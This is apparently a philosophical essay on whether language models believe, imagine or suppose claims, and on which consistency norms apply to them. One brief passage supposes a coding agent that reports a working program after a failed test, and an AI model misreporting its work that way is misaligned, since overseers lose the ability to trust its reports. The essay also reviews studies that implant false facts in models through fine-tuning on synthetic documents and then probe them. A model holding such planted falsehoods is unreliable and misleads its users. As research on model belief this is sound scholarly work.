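The marks of belief and imagining suggest four questions to ask when a model says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Do the model's other answers reflect the claim? Does the claim affect how the model uses tools, such as a program for booking trains? Does it persist after the story, supposition or conversation ends? Does the model revise it when given evidence against it?

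The table gives predictions, not results, for an agent that usually answers "Paris" and handles stories and suppositions as a competent person would. In the first row, the model outputs "Rome" only because the software happened to pick an improbable token.

| Setting | Spreads to other answers? | Guides tool use? | Survives the end of the frame? | Yields to evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Perhaps later in the same conversation | Perhaps, until a search result conflicts with it | No; a new conversation gives "Paris" | Yes, quickly |
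| Story | Only within the story | Only for the story, such as drawing its map | No | No; facts about the real tower do not refute the story |
| Supposition | Only to what follows from it | Only for the calculation | No | No; the user has stipulated it |
| Further training | To many related answers | Often | Yes, into new conversations | Probably, when asked to check the claim |

If these predictions are right, the accidental answer is more like a slip of the tongue, and is neither a belief nor an imagining. The story has the marks of imagining, although a belief about what is true in the story would predict the same behaviour. The supposition differs from the story mainly in its purpose. The trained model has several marks of belief, but it would be a borderline case because it would readily reject the claim on inspection.

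Tool use is an especially useful test because, unlike writing a sentence in a story, buying a ticket has effects outside the story. Suppose a user finishes a story about the Eiffel Tower in Rome and then asks the agent to book a real trip to the tower. If the agent books a train to Rome, the story has influenced a real action, much as an imagined monster can make a child hesitate to open a closet. The agent might also have mistaken the request for part of the story, so researchers should repeat the test with the end of the story clearly marked.

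### Implanted facts

The predictions for further training rest partly on work by Slocum and colleagues, who implanted 24 false claims in language models. One was that cakes usually bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. To see how far this claim spread, the researchers asked a model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. Document training and prompting both often led models to use the claim in such tasks. A third method, which edits the weights directly to change particular facts, mostly did not.

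The trained models held on to their claims better under challenge than the prompted ones. In one test, Slocum and colleagues told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second language model argued against the claim over four turns. Trained models often argued back, citing details from their training documents.

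A prompted claim therefore seems more like an acceptance than a belief, since the model uses it as a premise only while the context calls for it. Sutradhar and Roger found something similar when they trained a model to follow claims in its prompt. This training worked better than prompting the original model, but under repeated challenges the trained model still abandoned the claims more easily than a model that had learned them from thousands of documents.

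Plausible claims that a model learned from documents have most of the marks of belief, so there is little reason to describe them as intermediate. When Slocum and colleagues had a trained version of Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, this did not consistently weaken the false claims. In one case, the model mentioned that recipes commonly recommend 350°F but still chose 450°F. Two alternating states would not explain this well, because the model considered both temperatures in the same piece of reasoning.

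The model trained on a false law of gravity, which relied on the law in some tasks and rejected it in others, is a better example of in-between believing, but two alternating states would explain its behavior about as well. Training may have added a representation of the false law without removing the true one, so that physics problems activate the false one and requests for criticism activate the true one. To investigate this, researchers could ask the model to solve a problem and assess the law it used in the same answer. If it pointed out the conflict and revised its solution, that would suggest the two representations can interact. If it used the law and then rejected it without mentioning the conflict, alternation would seem more likely.

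Slocum and colleagues also used truth probes to look inside the models. The probes usually classified implanted claims as true, except for the most implausible ones. They usually classified claims given in a prompt as true too, although prompted models readily dropped those claims. The probes may therefore have detected what the current text treated as true rather than what the model believed.

In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes to find anything that distinguished the false claims from true statements. The probes picked out most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones, which were mainly about recent events. One probe relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may have represented some implanted claims somewhat like suppositions.

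This is the closest these experiments come to evidence for an intermediate attitude, in which a model uses a claim as it would a belief but represents it as hypothetical. The evidence is weak. Slocum and colleagues found that their documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and they suspect that the probe relied on this difference. A model could also represent a claim as unusual without disbelieving it.

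### True in fiction and true in fact

If models had a separate attitude for fiction, they might represent truths about stories differently from truths about the world. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), using Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical truths, ethical judgements and facts about fictional worlds, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. A probe trained on any one kind also worked well on the other four.

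Ying and colleagues also removed the information that the different kinds of truth shared and trained new probes on what was left. Each new probe still identified truths of the kind it had been trained on, but did little better than chance on the others. The model therefore represented some information common to fictional and factual truths and some specific to each.

The overlap does not show that the model confuses fiction with reality. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is usually short for a claim about what happens in Tolkien's novel, and anyone who knows the novel can believe that claim. It also matters how researchers label such sentences, and *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies statements about fictional entities as neither true nor false in the real world. Unlike a story that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the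 Frodo sentence does not conflict with any real fact.

Ying and colleagues came closer to such a conflict by telling the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth could then distinguish true statements from false ones little better than chance, but a probe trained on all the data, including the dishonest role, worked well. Some information about what is really true therefore remained available during the pretence, as it would for a human actor, though this does not show that the model used it. Altering the activations along the most general direction the researchers had found made the model's answers slightly worse. Directions specific to one kind of truth were better at making it favour correct answers.

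### A character's belief and reality

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied texts in which a character's belief conflicts with reality. In a typical text, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is actually red. Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked about the cup itself. To learn how a model keeps these answers separate, the researchers examined models from three families with 7 to 14 billion weights.

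Their method copies a small part of a model's activations from one text to another and checks whether the answer changes. In this way, Steele and colleagues found two components that do different jobs:

- A *value slot* holds the colour. When they located the slot using questions about Anna's belief, changing it also changed the answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of the effect. The part of the slot that controls the answer thus works almost the same way for believed and real colours.
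- A *router* acts where the model reads the question and selects which colour to report. Inserting the belief router from a text about another object made the model report the colour that Anna believed in, not the colour from the other text. There is a separate router for reality.

The models also use these routers in ordinary processing. When Steele and colleagues removed the belief router from OLMo-2-7B, correct answers about Anna's belief fell from 96% to zero. Removing the reality router reduced correct answers about the cup from 100% to 2%. When the text continued with "The cup is", which indicates neither perspective, the models usually gave the real colour.

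Steele, Wen and Han (2026) asked in a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, whether the same mechanism handles paintings, films, dreams, hypothetical situations and the past. In three smaller models, they located a router using one kind of context and tested it on others. The average scores were 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71, where 0 means no better than a random component and 1 means as good as in the original context. Paintings fitted the pattern less well than the other contexts.

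These results count against treating the router as a special faculty for imagining. It handles claims about yesterday as well as claims about hypothetical situations, and a person who says that a flower was blue yesterday is not imagining a blue flower. The router seems to keep track of the context in which a claim holds. This fits the idea that a model has one kind of attitude to many contents, such as that the cup is red and that it is green in the painting, but it is also compatible with separate attitudes that share a mechanism.

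There is little sign here of a state that blends belief and imagining. Two alternating states do not explain the results well either, because the researchers could read both colours from the model's activations at the same point in the text. The model differs from question to question only in which colour it reports.

Another experiment in the companion paper is more relevant to in-between believing. The text gave an object's colour and a rule, such as that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. In one model, Qwen2.5-3B, changing one component altered the colour the model reported but never altered who received the object. Changing a different component always altered the recipient but altered the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in a second model. What a model says can therefore conflict with what it infers, as happens in borderline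 believers. But the researchers caused this conflict by intervening, so the experiment does not show how often it happens without intervention.

Neither paper shows that a model believes or imagines anything, and Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the states they found are beliefs. A reader can remember that Anna thinks the cup is blue without thinking so herself. "Reality" in these texts is also just what another sentence states, since the model has no other information about the cup. A story about the Eiffel Tower would be a harder test, because the model would have to keep the story's claim separate from what it learned in training.

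### When a role lasts

Long conversations can make a role harder to distinguish from the model's view of the facts. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern in the activations of Gemma 3 27B that separated correct from incorrect answers to yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should give wrong answers, the pattern reversed. They then looked for a pattern that held with or without this instruction.

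Even the robust pattern changed during longer role play. Lampinen and colleagues gave the model a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and another in which a chatbot praises the spiritual power of chakras and finally describes itself as a god. The model still represented basic scientific facts correctly, but it came to represent incorrect answers to questions on the conversation's topic as factual. This happened even though another model or a person had written the chatbot's lines. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

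The result for the story fits imagining, since the fiction mostly stayed within the story. The longer role play resembles the immersion Schellenberg describes, in which an actor partly loses awareness that she is only imagining, so it could support an intermediate attitude. But the conversation might instead have changed the model's beliefs, or the pattern might reflect what the current character would say. Berger and Dung favour the last reading and take the result as evidence that such states belong to characters. The fact that scientific facts stayed stable does not refute this view, because a character who believes in chakras can still know that sound does not travel through a vacuum.

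Alternation explains one experiment particularly well. Lampinen and colleagues gave the model a script in which two chatbots argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the model's representation of the facts swung back and forth. One would expect this from a model that represents each speaker's view in turn, but not from one with a stable attitude between belief and imagining.

Interrupting the role with a real request, as a fire alarm interrupts a play, would help to separate the other explanations. Suppose a model has spent many turns as a guide to the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the user then says the game is over and asks for a real ticket to the tower. If the model books a trip to Paris and its internal representation returns to normal at once, it was probably tracking the role. If it books a trip to Rome and defends the choice, the claim that the tower is in Rome has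 outlasted the role and functions like a belief.

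## What consistency each attitude requires

A person who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris can tell a story in which it is in Rome without being inconsistent, but she would be inconsistent if she believed both. Whether a conflict between two attitudes is a fault depends on which attitudes they are, and belief has the strictest consistency requirements.

### The norms for belief

The simplest norm applies to outright beliefs, and the other two apply to credences:

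- *Consistency*: do not believe both p and not-p.
- *Probabilistic coherence*: have credences that obey the axioms of probability. Every credence lies between 0 and 1, a logical truth has credence 1 and a contradiction has credence 0. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each.
- *Conditionalization*: after learning E, and nothing stronger, replace the old credence in every proposition X with the old credence in X given E. If C is the old credence and C(E) is above 0, then

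C_new(X) = C(X and E) / C(E)

The second norm implies that credences in p and not-p must add up to 1, and that nobody should be more confident of a claim than of a weaker one that it entails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the example of someone who is more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five.

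To see how conditionalization works, suppose a woman has a credence of 0.9 that her keys are in the car. She takes a quick look, which would miss them half the time if they were there, and does not see them. Before she looked, her credence that the keys were in the car and she would miss them was 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Adding her credence of 0.1 that they were elsewhere gives 0.55, her old credence that she would not see them. Her new credence that they are in the car should therefore be 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82.

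Consistency and probabilistic coherence are norms at a time, because they concern attitudes that a person has at the same moment. Someone who believed on Monday that the library was open and on Tuesday that it was closed has violated neither norm, and may have learned something new in between. Conditionalization is a norm over time, and philosophers disagree about whether there are any such norms for belief. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report in *Structural Rationality* that Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss deny that there are, while others think that people ought not to abandon beliefs arbitrarily. A compromise is to require only that people *plan* to conditionalize, since a person has a plan at a single time. But this does not explain what is wrong with someone who makes the plan and then ignores it for no reason.

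Norms at a time can also conflict with norms over time, as Heinzelmann (2024) argues for intentions in *Rationality is not coherence*. One norm requires people to intend what they judge they ought to do, another requires them to keep their intentions over time if other things are equal, and sometimes people cannot satisfy both. Conditionalization does not conflict with probabilistic coherence in this way, because conditioning coherent credences on new evidence always produces coherent credences.

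The consistency norm forbids holding inconsistent beliefs together, but it doesn't specify which one to give up. In an example from Kiesewetter and Worsnip, Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarchist would disagree about which belief he should give up, but both can see that he should not hold the two together. In a similar example, Ali believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. Consistency does not require him to conclude that he can fly, because he could instead stop believing that he is Superman, which his evidence strongly favours.

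### Why belief should be consistent

A belief is correct only if it is true. Since p and not-p cannot both be true, anyone who believes both has at least one incorrect belief. Hofweber and colleagues connect this with what beliefs are about. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, even when their evidence about it conflicts.

This shows that one belief in a contradictory pair is false, but the other is true. To show that believing both is worse than believing neither, we have to compare the value of a true belief, R, with the badness of a false one, W. Believing both p and not-p is worth R − W, whichever is true, and suspending judgement is worth 0. Suspending judgement is therefore better if W is greater than R.

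The argument therefore depends on the premise that it is worse to be wrong than it is good to be right. If R were greater than W, people would do well to believe every claim and its denial. Few people would accept that, which is some reason to accept the premise.

### The accuracy argument

An older argument for coherent credences uses bets. A man with credences of 0.8 in p and 0.4 in not-p should be willing to pay 80 pence for a ticket worth £1 if p is true, and 40 pence for one worth £1 if p is false. If he buys both, he spends £1.20 and gets back £1 whether or not p is true. Critics reply that the risk of losing money to a clever bookmaker might be a symptom of irrationality, but cannot be what makes the man irrational, because he may never meet such a bookmaker.

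In 1998, the philosopher James M. Joyce gave an argument that depends only on how close credences are to the truth. The ideal credence is 1 in a true proposition and 0 in a false one. One way to measure inaccuracy is to square each credence's distance from its ideal and add the results. The table compares the man's credences with a coherent pair.

| Credences | Squared error if p is true | Squared error if p is false |
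|---|---|---|
| 0.8 in p, 0.4 in not-p | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 |
| 0.7 in p, 0.3 in not-p | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

The coherent pair is closer to the truth either way, so the man can tell that his credences are needlessly inaccurate without knowing whether p is true.

We can see why by plotting credence in p along one axis and credence in not-p along the other. The coherent pairs form a straight line from (1, 0), the ideal credences if p is true, to (0, 1), the ideal credences if p is false. The man's pair, (0.8, 0.4), lies off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.7, 0.3). Moving there brings him closer to every point on the line, including both ends. By Pythagoras' theorem, his squared error falls by 0.02 whether p is true or false. Someone already on the line cannot get closer to both ends, because moving towards one takes her further from the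 other.

The same holds for larger sets of propositions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate however the world turns out, while no coherent set has such an alternative. Joyce and his followers conclude that incoherent credences are irrational.

The result depends on how we measure inaccuracy. If we add up the distances instead of their squares, the man's pair and the coherent pair both score 0.6 if p is true and 1.4 if p is false, so switching to the coherent pair wouldn't make him more accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes several attempts to justify a choice of measure. The most common requirement now is that a measure be strictly proper, which means that anyone with coherent credences expects those credences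 to score better than any others.

Squared error meets this requirement, but plain distance does not. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in p expects an average distance of 0.42 from the truth if she keeps that credence, and only 0.3 if she raises it to 1. If she tried to minimize plain distance, she would therefore become certain without any new evidence. This seems a good reason to reject plain distance as a measure of how good her credences are.

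Aaron Bronfman objected that even acceptable measures can disagree about which coherent credences would be an improvement. A switch that is safe on one measure might risk a large loss on another, so the man might reasonably keep the credences he has. This objection has less force for someone who has settled on one measure.

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised a different problem. Suppose a woman knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and her credence is 0.7 in heads but 0.6 in tails. Every pair of credences that is certain to be more accurate than hers, by squared error, has a credence in heads other than 0.7, so she could not adopt one without ignoring what she knows about the coin. But if she understands that the coin must land one way or the other, her evidence also implies that tails has a 0.3 chance. Her credence in tails does not fit that evidence, and correcting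 it to 0.3 would make her coherent.

### Kolodny's challenge

Niko Kolodny asks what reason people have to be coherent, apart from their reasons for each particular belief. In *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?* (2008), he calls requirements "of formal coherence as such" a myth. According to Daoust (2020), Kolodny thinks there is no reason to be consistent, because what matters is having true beliefs.

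Suppose a detective believes that the butler was in the house at midnight and also that he was not. Her evidence cannot adequately support both beliefs, so at least one was already a mistake. If she follows the evidence, the contradiction will disappear. On Kolodny's view, a separate norm of consistency is therefore unnecessary. It also seems odd to adopt a belief just because it fits one's other beliefs. The detective could become consistent by dropping the better-supported belief, but she would then be worse informed.

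Some defenders of the norm offer a further reason to be consistent, which is that consistency is necessary for governing oneself or for being intelligible to other people. Kiesewetter and Worsnip note that each proposal has to show both that consistency is necessary for the good in question and that everyone has reason to want that good. A single contradiction about a butler probably does not make the detective unintelligible. Other philosophers hold that consistency needs no further justification, but critics find it fetishistic to pursue consistency for its own sake.

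Another response is to look for attitudes that the evidence permits individually but that are incoherent together. Someone's evidence about the weather might be vague enough to permit a credence in rain of either 0.60 or 0.61, and so a credence in no rain of either 0.40 or 0.39. If she chose 0.61 for rain and 0.40 for no rain, the evidence would permit each credence, but they would add up to 1.01. She could therefore follow the evidence and still be incoherent. Defenders of Kolodny's view can reply that evidence never permits more than one exact credence, or that vague evidence calls for a range of credences instead. Both replies are reasonable, and the incoherence in the example is small.

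Joyce's argument partly answers Kolodny, because it justifies coherence in terms of accuracy, which Kolodny also values. But the argument isn't enough to work out how people should correct their credences, because that depends on their evidence. The man with credences of 0.8 and 0.4 would certainly become more accurate by moving to 0.7 and 0.3. If his evidence supports a credence of 0.4 in p, however, he should move to 0.4 and 0.6, although this would make him less accurate if p turned out to be true. Consistency and coherence therefore seem most useful for detecting mistakes, especially when we don't know what evidence someone has.

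### The preface paradox

In 1965, David Makinson described a case in which inconsistent beliefs seem reasonable. An author has carefully checked every claim in her long book and believes each one. She also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that at least one of her claims is false. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet she seems more sensible than an author who believes he has made no mistakes.

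Suppose a writer's book makes 100 claims, and she has a credence of 0.99 in each. If the claims are independent, so that the truth of one does not affect the chances of the others, her credence that they are all true should be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and her credence that the book contains a mistake should be about 0.63. These credences are coherent. If the claims were not independent, for example because they all came from a single archive that was either genuine or forged, the chance that they were all true could be close to 0.99.

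The conflict appears when we turn credences into outright beliefs. Many philosophers think a person should believe whatever she is sufficiently confident of. If the threshold is 0.6, the author should believe all 100 claims and also that at least one of them is false. If it is 0.9, the same problem arises once the book contains 230 claims. A threshold of 1 would prevent the conflict, but people would then believe very little.

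The earlier argument about the value of truth does not rule out the author's beliefs. It rules out a pair of contradictory beliefs because at most one can be true, but 100 of the author's 101 beliefs can be true. Holding all 101 is certain to be worse than holding none only if a false belief is more than 100 times as bad as a true one is good. If the author had those values, she should believe a claim only if her credence in it were above about 0.9901. Her credences are 0.99, so she would not believe the claims in her own book.

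Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe two ways of accepting that the author is reasonable. One, from John MacFarlane, is that her evidence supports inconsistent beliefs and so conflicts with the norm of consistency. The other, which Worsnip has defended, is that beliefs like hers do not break any norm. A third option is to say that she is very confident of each claim but does not fully believe every one. This seems hard to reconcile with how she asserts the claims and relies on them in her work.

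The paradox gives a strong reason to doubt that people must avoid every inconsistency in a large set of beliefs. It does not undermine the norm against believing both p and not-p, because coherent credences in p and not-p add up to 1 and so cannot both be above one half.

The requirement that beliefs be consistent also has practical limits. An inconsistency might be so subtle that only a long proof would reveal it, and some philosophers think inconsistent beliefs are irrational only if a person keeps them after recognising the conflict. People do not have to believe everything that follows from their beliefs, because doing so would fill their minds with trivial consequences.

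### Imagining, supposing and accepting

What a person imagines is not judged by whether it is true, so she can imagine something that contradicts her beliefs without making a mistake. She can also imagine a dragon that breathes fire in one story and a dragon that fears fire in another.

Within a single story, people usually keep what they imagine consistent. The children at Leslie's pretend tea party imagined the cup as empty after it was tipped. But any requirement to be consistent comes from the activity. If a detective novel gives the victim one brother in the second chapter and none in the ninth, readers cannot solve the mystery, and the author has probably made a mistake. In a comic fantasy, the same contradiction might be a joke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Nicholas Wiltsher's view that imagining is a process with its own rules for moving between thoughts, and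 that it can magnify or distort them. On a view like this, an inference that would be bad reasoning about the world could be a good step in a daydream.

Beliefs about a story, however, are subject to the same norm of consistency as beliefs about anything else. Someone who believes both that Hamlet dies at the end of Shakespeare's play and that he survives it has contradictory beliefs about the play.

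A supposition can also contradict a person's beliefs, but she has to accept what follows from it for as long as she supposes it. The mathematician who supposes that there is a largest prime number can multiply all the primes up to that number and add 1. Dividing the result by any of those primes leaves a remainder of 1, so it must have a prime factor that is not among them. This contradicts her supposition, and she concludes that there is no largest prime. If she had dropped the supposition halfway through, she would have proved nothing. Once she has finished, she can suppose the opposite in another argument.

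Supposing something is also closely related to conditionalization. Before looking in the car, the woman with the missing keys could have supposed that she would not see them, and asked how confident she would then be that they were there. The answer was about 0.82. Conditionalization requires her to adopt that credence once she has looked and not seen the keys. If she had only been supposing, her actual credence should have stayed at 0.9.

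The things a person accepts for a single purpose must be consistent with each other. A defence lawyer who accepts her client's innocence for a trial cannot plan one witness's evidence on the premise that he was at home and another's on the premise that he was abroad. She may still argue that he was not at the scene and that, if he was, he acted in self-defence. These arguments are consistent because she accepts the first claim and only supposes its opposite to make the second argument.

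Acceptances can conflict when they serve different purposes. Bratman's planner, for example, assumes higher building costs for her budget than for a bet. But if she used both sets of costs to work out how much to borrow, her budget would not add up. This norm of consistency is practical, because conflicting premises spoil a plan whether or not either is true.

### Intermediate attitudes and divided minds

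It is less clear what consistency requires of attitudes between belief and imagining. For a distinct attitude, such as Van Leeuwen's religious credence, the answer depends largely on whether truth is its standard of correctness. If it is, someone with a religious credence that the world is young and a factual belief that it is old has at least one incorrect attitude. If truth is not the standard, the conflict may be as harmless as one between a story and a belief. But many religious people would say that it matters whether their doctrines are true, which counts against treating the conflict as harmless.

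The norm of consistency is about people who believe both p and not-p, so it may not cover a borderline believer. Juliet, who argues sincerely for racial equality but reacts as if it were false, may not clearly believe either that it is true or that it is false. She still seems open to criticism, since some of her dispositions treat as false what others treat as true. Daniel Fogal's account of rationality, which Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe, may suit her better. Fogal proposes that attitudes exert varying degrees of rational pressure on one another, rather than being subject to strict requirements. Juliet's considered judgement would then put pressure on her to change her reactions, even if she only partly believes the opposite.

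Some people hold two ordinary beliefs that conflict, without considering them together. Suppose Rosa believes she has a meeting on Thursday when she thinks about work, but believes she is free that day when she thinks about her family. She doesn't consider the two beliefs together until she agrees to take her father to lunch on Thursday. Does she break the norm?

Rosa seems to break the norm, but she does not seem much to blame, because nobody can compare all their beliefs with one another. Another answer is that the norm applies to each compartment of her mind separately, and each is consistent. But truth is the standard for beliefs in both compartments, and one of her beliefs about Thursday is false even if she keeps them apart. Philosophers who think that only recognised inconsistencies are irrational would say that she becomes irrational if she notices the conflict and does nothing.

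Rosa probably has both beliefs at once, since people keep most beliefs while thinking about something else. If she instead lost one belief whenever she gained the other, she would never break a norm on what to believe at a single time. Her fault would be changing her mind about Thursday without new evidence, which is a fault only if there are norms on how beliefs change over time.

### A standard for beliefs or a condition for having them

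Consistency may also help to determine whether someone has beliefs at all. Donald Davidson argued that we can work out what a person believes only if we find her largely consistent. In Daniel Dennett's interpretationism, we likewise start by assuming that she is rational.

Suppose a man says the shop is shut, sets off to buy milk there, tells his neighbour it is open, and is never surprised by what he finds. It would be no more accurate to say he believes the shop is shut than to say he believes it is open. If he were like this about everything, we would have no basis for attributing any particular belief to him. Davidson and Dennett conclude that he would not have any. Someone who thinks beliefs are states inside the head could reply that the man might have beliefs nobody can identify.

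Perfect consistency cannot be a condition for having beliefs, because Rosa and the author of the preface plainly have many beliefs without being perfectly consistent. If norms must be possible to break, such a condition would also rule out a norm of consistency. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe sceptics who argue that there are no norms against incoherent attitudes, because nobody can really have such attitudes. Davidson and Dennett can avoid this conclusion because they require only that a person be consistent on the whole, so the norm can apply to the contradictions that remain.

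Worsnip suggests a more specific condition, that people with contradictory beliefs must be disposed to revise them when fully aware of both. When Rosa notices she has promised to be in two places on Thursday, she will surely change her mind about one of them. If she saw the conflict clearly and felt no need to change anything, we might doubt that she held both beliefs. Philosophers who think some contradictions are true are a difficult case, because they may accept one calmly after years of reflection and seem to believe what they say. Worsnip's condition may therefore be too strong for unusual subjects, even if it is right about ordinary ones.

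A person who falls short of the standard has irrational beliefs, while someone who failed the condition would have no beliefs and would be arational in this respect. No exact number of contradictions separates the two. The man who keeps contradicting himself about the shop may be an in-between case only about the shop, and have perfectly good beliefs about his family and work.

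## Whether consistency norms apply to what language models say

People ought to be consistent partly because they have beliefs, partly because they make claims to one another, and partly because others rely on what they write. Each of these could also be a source of consistency norms for language models:

- *Truth.* If a model has beliefs, their standard of correctness is truth, and two contradictory beliefs cannot both meet it.
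- *Assertion.* Someone who tells others that something is so makes a commitment to them, whatever she privately believes, and she breaks it if she later denies the claim without withdrawing it.
- *Purpose.* People use some texts to find things out, and a text that contradicts itself serves them badly.

These sources of consistency norms are independent of one another. A press officer who announces on Monday that a factory will stay open and on Tuesday that it will close owes reporters an explanation, even if she never believed the first statement. A railway timetable that lists the same train at both 9:10 and 9:40 is defective, although it has no beliefs and makes no commitments.

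### Belief's aim at truth

Hofweber and colleagues apply consistency norms to the same models they are willing to attribute beliefs to, such as those fine-tuned for truthfulness. They use Joyce's accuracy argument to extend these norms to credences. They regard a purely pre-trained model as arational because its states only have to match the training text.

The text used to pre-train language models is full of contradictions. Suppose the people in it usually say "yes" to whatever they are asked, including both "Is the museum open on Mondays?" and "Is the museum closed on Mondays?" A model that predicts this text perfectly will give "yes" a probability above one half after both questions. If developers required the model to answer coherently, they would make it worse at predicting the text, which is what pre-training optimises it to do.

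Hofweber and colleagues think a fine-tuned model faces competing requirements because it has been through both kinds of training. If it answers yes to both questions about the museum, it may have failed to be consistent or succeeded in matching its training text, and its answers alone do not show which. To separate the two, they propose training models from scratch on partly artificial text whose inconsistency researchers can control. If the text contained no contradictions, any contradiction in the model's beliefs would be a failure of rationality. Researchers cannot easily sort existing text by consistency, because checking a large body of claims takes an enormous amount of computation.

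Matching the text probably could not excuse a contradiction, though. If a woman's parents taught her contradictory things about the museum, that explains her contradictory beliefs, but one of them is still false. If fine-tuning has made truth a standard for a model's states, the same is true of the model. The norm then still applies, although the inconsistent text makes it harder to find out why the model broke it.

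A model does not need contradictory beliefs to predict contradictory text. A historian may know that one chronicle dates a battle to spring and another to autumn. She could write a continuation of either chronicle that keeps to its date, while believing only one of the dates, or neither. A model that kept track of which source says what could do the same.

### The Minimal Assent Connection

Probabilistic coherence is a norm for credences, and it is not obvious what a language model's credences would be. The probabilities that the model assigns to tokens do not measure how strongly it believes a proposition. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", for instance, the model splits probability among "Paris", "France" and "the seventh arrondissement", although all three continuations are true.

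Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to get from tokens to credences, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection. It starts with the question "Is it the case that p?" and the probability that the model will answer "yes". This probability alone would be too low, because the model might also agree by saying "indeed" or "sure", or might avoid the question. They therefore add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent to p, do the same for all the replies that dissent, and leave out everything else:

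credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent)

Let p be the proposition that the museum is open on Mondays. Suppose that a model asked about p assents with probability 0.64, dissents with probability 0.16 and replies in some other way with probability 0.20. Its credence in p is 0.64 / 0.80, or 0.8. When asked about not-p, it assents with probability 0.36 and dissents with probability 0.54, so its credence in not-p is 0.36 / 0.90, or 0.4. These credences are incoherent because they add up to 1.2. By Joyce's argument, credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would be closer to the truth whether or not the museum is open.

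The definition allows this kind of failure. Here the model dissents from p with probability 0.16 and assents to not-p with probability 0.36. Hofweber and colleagues think the two probabilities should match in a rational believer, but they don't treat the match as part of what credence is. For a similar reason, they leave out replies such as "I am quite sure". These replies describe the model's confidence, and whether they fit its credences is a separate question.

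The method's main limit is that it measures only revealed belief, the belief that a model's answers express. If a model had learned to lie about the museum, the formula would measure how strongly its answers express the lie, and if the question came up inside a story, it would measure the narrator's belief. The formula also produces a number for a purely pre-trained model, which Hofweber and colleagues themselves say has no beliefs, so having such a number does not show that a model has credences.

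Another difficulty is that people can answer "yes" every time without being certain. If someone with a credence of 0.7 that the museum is open has to answer yes or no, she will probably say yes every time. If a model did this, the formula would give it a credence of 1.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give some reason to expect this. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three subjects, including screening patients for kidney disease, and used the answers to estimate a single degree of belief for each case. The more capable the model, the closer its yes-or-no decisions came to switching abruptly at a threshold. If replies to "Is it the case that p?" follow the same pattern, the formula will exaggerate how confident capable models are.

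It may be better to ask a model for a probability. Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers over 90% as well as all the remaining answers combined. This still measures revealed belief, because a model could also misstate a probability.

### Evidence from documents and tools

Hofweber and colleagues deny that norms for updating beliefs, such as conditionalization, apply to the language models of 2024. People get evidence by perceiving the world or from what others tell them, but these models do not perceive anything. Training a model on pictures from comic books would not help, because they lack the right connection to the world. Developers can change a model's beliefs by fine-tuning or editing it, but these changes are made from outside and are not responses to evidence. Norms for beliefs held at a single time still apply to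 the resulting beliefs.

This last point still seems right about changes to a model's weights. But many models now read documents that users supply, search the web and run programs while their weights stay fixed. Hofweber and colleagues accept that people get evidence from what others tell them, and a document in a prompt seems to count as such evidence. A program's output also differs from a comic-book picture, because it was caused by what the program did.

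Conditionalization can also determine what an agent should conclude. Suppose a coding agent has a credence of 0.8 that its program works. It runs a test that a working program always passes and a faulty one passes a quarter of the time. The probability of a pass is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.85. If the program passes, the agent's credence should rise to 0.8 / 0.85, or about 0.94, and if it fails, the credence should fall to 0. An agent that still reported a working program after a failed test would be open to the same criticism as a human programmer who did the same.

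Someone who agrees with Hofweber and colleagues could reply that text in a prompt is not yet evidence, since a prompt may also contain a story, a supposition or a forgery. But people face the same problem when they judge whether a newspaper article is satire. Strictly, the agent learns only that its prompt contains certain words, and how much this should change its credences depends on where the words came from. This makes the norm harder to apply, but it doesn't show that the agent has no evidence.

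Smolin and Wilder show that what an instance states depends on the earlier text of its conversation. They had two models reason about the same case several times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. The pieces of reasoning differed by chance and brought in no new facts, so an ideal reasoner would have reached the same probability each time. This dependence is therefore not yet evidence of good updating.

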